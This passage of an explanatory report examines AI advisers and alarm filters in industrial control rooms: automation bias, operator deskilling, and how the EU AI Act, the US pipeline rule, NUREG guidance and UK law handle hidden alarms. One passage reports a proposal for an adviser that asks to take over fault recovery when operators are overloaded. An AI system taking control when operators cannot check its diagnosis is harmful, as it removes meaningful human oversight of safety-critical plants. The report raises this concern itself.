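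The risk from an AI adviser depends on how operators use it. A troubleshooting agent normally starts after someone has noticed a problem, so the main danger is a commission error. Software that monitors the plant continuously can also cause omission errors, because operators may assume that no alert means no problem. In a training simulator, neither error can damage a plant. The instructor also knows which fault is running and can count how often the AI fails to detect it.

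A short trial in a working plant will usually include too few serious faults to show how often the software misses them. If a unit has five serious faults a year of the kind the software should detect, a three-month trial would include about one, and 29 per cent of such trials would include none. A supplier could therefore report a flawless trial in which the software had none of these faults to detect. Buyers should ask how many known past faults the software missed or misidentified. They should also ask whether operators still see the original alarms and trends beside the software's conclusions.

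Nuclear researchers are still working out how to present AI diagnoses to operators. Cho and Lee (2026) write in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* that diagnostic models perform strongly, but that there has been limited discussion of how to give operators the results. At Idaho National Laboratory, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) examined in *Trustworthiness and Trust* which factors help people work successfully with AI in nuclear plants.

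### New operators and wider responsibilities

The case for AI advisers is strongest for inexperienced staff. Participants in the formaldehyde study had about an hour of training, and the adviser helped them act within a minute or two on faults they had never handled. New operators are in a similar position, especially on a night shift with no experienced colleague nearby. Abbas and colleagues recommend their system for junior operators in training, and for experienced operators when too many alarms arrive together.

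Skipping diagnosis could also harm new operators the most. Suppose an operator handles 40 faults a year and an adviser correctly diagnoses 95 per cent of them. The operator then has to find the cause of only two faults a year without its help, and these are likely to be the hardest. An operator who learned the job with the adviser may never have diagnosed even an easy fault alone.

An employer may also use the adviser as a reason to give each operator more equipment to supervise. The measured time savings do not justify this, since saving three minutes on each of 40 faults a year comes to only two hours. To supervise a second unit, the operator would have to spend much less time watching the first, and that watching catches faults the adviser misses. The operator would get more practice because a wider area has more faults, but would know each unit less well.

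Abbas and colleagues' software used records of the process and the operator's actions to predict, with 95.8 per cent accuracy, whether a participant would handle an upset successfully. They suggest that a future version could go further and ask for approval to take over the recovery when the operator is overloaded or likely to fail. This might prevent an accident if the diagnosis is right. But the request would come when the operator has the least time to check the diagnosis, and an operator who is about to fail would struggle to recognise that it is wrong.

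Plants could keep some of the AI adviser's benefit while losing less skill by having operators regularly diagnose faults in a simulator. The adviser would be switched off in some sessions and give wrong advice with high displayed confidence in others. The sessions would also show managers how many of their operators follow bad advice.

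## What laws, regulators and guidance require

No regulator discussed in this section explicitly requires plants to test operators with deliberately wrong advice. Laws on AI cover people's reliance on software but contain little about alarms. Rules for control rooms cover hidden alarms, but most were written before AI advisers existed.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Providers, usually the companies that develop the software, must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, particularly when the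 system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For an AI alarm filter, the provider might add a display of withheld alarms, and the plant would have to give someone the time and training to use it.

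The Act describes automation bias as relying too much on a system's output. This clearly covers an operator who follows a wrong diagnosis, but it is less clear whether it covers one who misses a leak because the software displayed nothing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count false negatives as incorrect outputs, so displaying nothing during a fault is probably an output too.

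### Which plants the Act covers

Software can count as high-risk in two ways. One is by falling into the critical-infrastructure category, which covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Refineries, chemical plants and oil pipelines are not on the list.

Software used in gas pipelines and power stations may count as high-risk. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft guidelines treat it as high-risk only if the company using it is officially designated a "critical entity" and the software directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. The same leak detector could therefore be high-risk at one gas company and not at another.

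The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples, several of which resemble the monitoring software and advisers in earlier sections.

| Software | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in electricity grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdown | High-risk |
| Detects anomalies in electricity grid data for an operator to check | Not high-risk |
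| Warns a grid control centre of a coming outage | Not high-risk |
| Predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | Not high-risk |
| Controls robots that patrol a heating plant and only detect problems | Not high-risk |

The first two descriptions could fit the same product. The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings is also incomplete. The Commission argues that a wrong warning does not itself cause an outage. This argument holds for a false alarm, but it overlooks operators who stop checking because the system is silent. Its better argument, that the warning is only one of several precautions, works only if operators keep using the others.

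Article 14 singles out systems that provide information or recommendations as the ones where automation bias matters most. Under these exclusions, however, many such systems in critical infrastructure would not be high-risk, so Article 14 would not apply to them. A supplier could not avoid the high-risk class just by adding a person to approve each action, because human involvement has no effect on classification under the draft, according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm.

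The other route could cover a chemical plant. It applies to safety components of products regulated by EU safety law, such as pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, if the product must undergo a third-party assessment. The European Commission's examples are software that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown, and software that monitors gas concentrations and triggers a shutdown. On this route, detecting abnormal behaviour that could lead to harm can itself be a safety function. Software sold separately, as an add-on or a remote service, can also qualify.

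The software still has to be part of a regulated product. A program that protects one reactor vessel could meet that condition, but an alarm filter or advisory system for a whole refinery may not belong to any single product. Many of the systems discussed in earlier sections could therefore fall outside both routes.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act so that software used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance or convenience is not a safety component. Software whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component, whatever its stated purpose. Marketing an alarm filter as a convenience should therefore not exempt it from the rules for regulated products if hiding the wrong alarm could injure someone.

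The same regulation took machinery out of the part of the Act where Article 14 applies directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For pressure equipment and other products still under the Act's main rules, the Commission can also limit certain duties, including those in Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection.

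Deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whether or not their software is high-risk. For a refinery, this could include teaching operators how an AI adviser fails. Since the 2026 amendment, companies no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy.

### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind providers of industrial monitoring software. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

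Even then, systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells its first copy of an infrastructure monitor in November 2027 could go on selling identical copies for years. Regulators will have to decide which kinds of retraining count as a significant change to a learned monitor. Public authorities, however, must make their existing systems comply by 2 August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald.

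Companies preparing for these dates have little detailed guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two 2025 deadlines for technical standards on high-risk AI. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission has promised the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026, so the examples in the table could still change.

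### Can a law require awareness?

Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single bad decision is rarely enough to show that automation bias caused it. A court would probably have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions operators received or check the timing of the operators' decisions for signs of inattention.

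The AutoCAMS experiments show what such an expert could and could not establish. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 18 of 42 aided students and 1 of 14 unaided students got the same fault wrong. If the aid never prevented anyone from making this particular mistake, it caused about five sixths of the aided students' errors:

(18/42 − 1/14) / (18/42) = 5/6 ≈ 83%

An expert could say that the aid probably caused a given student's error, but could not identify which students would have made it anyway. Estimating that probability also requires a group that faces the same fault without the aid, and Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting a real case this way would usually cost too much.

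In one respect, a plant is an easier case than hiring, where people may disagree about what a fair decision would have been. In a plant, investigators can often establish whether a valve was open or a tank was leaking, although they may have to work from damaged equipment and faulty instruments.

A deeper objection is that awareness may do little good. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat the duty as only a notification requirement and meet it with a paragraph in the manual. Such a paragraph would probably achieve little, since most of the students who received only a warning in a study by Bahner and colleagues still missed the first unannounced fault.

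Article 14 requires more than a warning, because people must be able to oversee the system effectively, with suitable interface tools. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that effectiveness should be the legal test. Under that test, repeated automation bias could be evidence that a provider had failed in its duty, even if every operator had read the warning. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that deployers share the duty for the causes they control, such as workload and training. This division suits a control room, where the supplier decides whether the system shows the evidence for a diagnosis beside it, and plant management decides how many units one operator has to watch.

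Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards should refer to the latest research on automation bias. They think testing the people and the system together might be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. Plants that already train crews in simulators could probably run such tests for less than most organisations.

The Act names no bias other than automation bias, and a provider that worries only about over-reliance could make operators too ready to dismiss correct output. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that such overcorrection could be harmful. Dismissing correct output in a control room could be disastrous, as when Enbridge's staff explained away true leak alarms at Marshall.

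### The US pipeline rule

American pipeline companies have a much more specific duty to look for hidden alarms. In December 2009, the federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, issued a control-room rule that required companies to manage alarms, define controllers' responsibilities and prevent fatigue (PHMSA, 2009). Controllers are the people who watch the pipeline through its supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system.

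The current text for oil and other hazardous liquids is in eCFR's *§ 195.446 Control room management*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations. At least once each calendar month, a company must identify safety-related points in the SCADA system that:

- have been "off scan", meaning that the system has stopped updating their values;
- have had their alarms inhibited;
- have given false alarms;
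- have kept a forced or manually entered value for longer than maintenance or operation required.

Each of these can hide a fault. If a technician sets the leaking tank's outflow reading to a constant 100 cubic metres an hour while repairing the meter, and forgets to restore the live signal, comparing inflow with outflow won't reveal the leak. A monthly review should find the false value. Listing false alarms is also useful, because controllers learn to ignore them.

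However, an inhibited alarm could stay off for almost two months before the next review. A company that checks on 1 July and 31 August has checked once in each calendar month, but an alarm inhibited on 2 July could go unreviewed until the second check. The controller on duty also needs a current list of inhibited alarms, which the monthly duty does not guarantee.

Companies must also check alarm settings and descriptions at least once each calendar year, and when someone calibrates or changes the instruments. They must review the alarm plan every year and monitor whether controllers have enough time to analyse alarms and react to them. These duties address overload as well as hidden alarms, so a company cannot satisfy the rule by turning every alarm back on.

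PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018) covers both this rule and its counterpart for gas pipelines, § 192.631. The liquid rule's deadlines for procedures fell in 2011 and 2012, so the alarm-management duties were not yet mandatory when the pipeline at Marshall burst in 2010.

The rule is less suited to learned monitoring models. If a model treats a leak as normal variation, it raises no alarm, so the company has no inhibited alarm to find. The separate duty to ensure that safety-related alarms are accurate may help, but only if someone checks whether the model missed known leaks.

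Training has a similar gap, because the rule does not require any exercise to include wrong output from the software. Companies must use a simulator or a tabletop exercise to train controllers to recognise abnormal conditions, including several at once. They must also hold team exercises with the other staff who would work with controllers during an upset. A tabletop exercise can teach a team to question an analyst's explanation, but it cannot show whether a controller would notice a small change on a real screen.

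### Nuclear control rooms

NUREG-0700, the guide that U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use to review control-room designs, gives more detailed advice on what alarm software may hide. The guide is not law, and a company can propose another way to meet the safety requirements.

NUREG-0700 recommends processing alarms so that crews can find the important ones during an upset. Like the Norwegian guidance, it uses "filtering" to mean only complete removal, which it reserves for alarms with no operational significance. If the software suppresses an alarm instead, operators should be able to call it up by a method that is not too complicated.

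A design can therefore keep the main list short and still let operators check the expected alarms after a reactor trip, as the Loviisa crews wanted. But someone has to decide beforehand which alarms have no operational significance, and that judgement can be wrong if a fault occurs that nobody foresaw.

A companion guide, NUREG-0711, calls for trials of the finished control room with crews in a simulator, including scenarios with failed instruments and the loss of alarm processing or displays. Such trials come closer than the pipeline rule to testing whether operators can cope with faulty software. However, a blank alarm screen is easier to notice than a single missing alarm, so a good set of trials would include both.

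### Guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, including those of Australia and Britain, issued joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to keep people responsible for safety decisions and warn against leaving such decisions to language models. They also recommend having a way to bypass or shut off the AI and run the plant without it.

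The agencies recognise that this fallback depends on people as well as equipment. Operators who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so the agencies advise companies to maintain those skills. The AutoCAMS results on manual control support this advice. But a fallback helps only once someone knows that the AI has failed, and operators will not use it while the software wrongly indicates that everything is normal.

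Britain relies mainly on general safety law. The Health and Safety Executive expects companies to assess the risks of AI that affects health and safety, and to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. This applies to a chemical plant whatever category its software falls into, which avoids the gaps in the EU Act. But companies get no specific instructions about hidden alarms or wrong diagnoses and have to identify those risks themselves. For nuclear plants, the British, Canadian and American regulators published joint principles on AI in 2024, under which the necessary safeguards depend on the consequences of a failure and the system's autonomy.

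### Hidden alarms, retrieval and testing

| Instrument | May software hide an alarm? | Can the operator retrieve it? | Must anyone test whether operators catch the software's errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No specific rule | No specific rule, but operators must be able to monitor and interpret the system | No explicit test, though oversight must be effective |
| US pipeline rule | Yes, with monthly identification of inhibited safety alarms | No explicit requirement | No, but controllers must train for abnormal conditions |
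| NUREG-0700 and NUREG-0711 | Yes, but complete removal only for alarms with no operational significance | Yes, for suppressed alarms | Recommended crew trials include failures of instruments and alarm processing |
| Joint guidance from CISA and partners | No specific rule | No specific rule | No explicit test of operators, but advice on oversight and fallback |
| British health and safety law | No specific rule for AI | No specific rule for AI | Only if the risk assessment shows a need |

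Industry standards such as IEC 62682 partly fill the gap in the first two columns, with requirements for recording and displaying suppressed alarms. A company can check whether it meets these requirements by inspecting the software, without involving an operator.

The last column is harder to satisfy because it concerns people and software together. A supplier can prove that its list of withheld alarms works, and a plant can prove that every operator attended a course on automation bias, even if no operator would open the list during a real fault. A regulator could close this gap without banning any kind of filter by asking for the results of simulator sessions in which the software hid a needed alarm or gave a wrong diagnosis.
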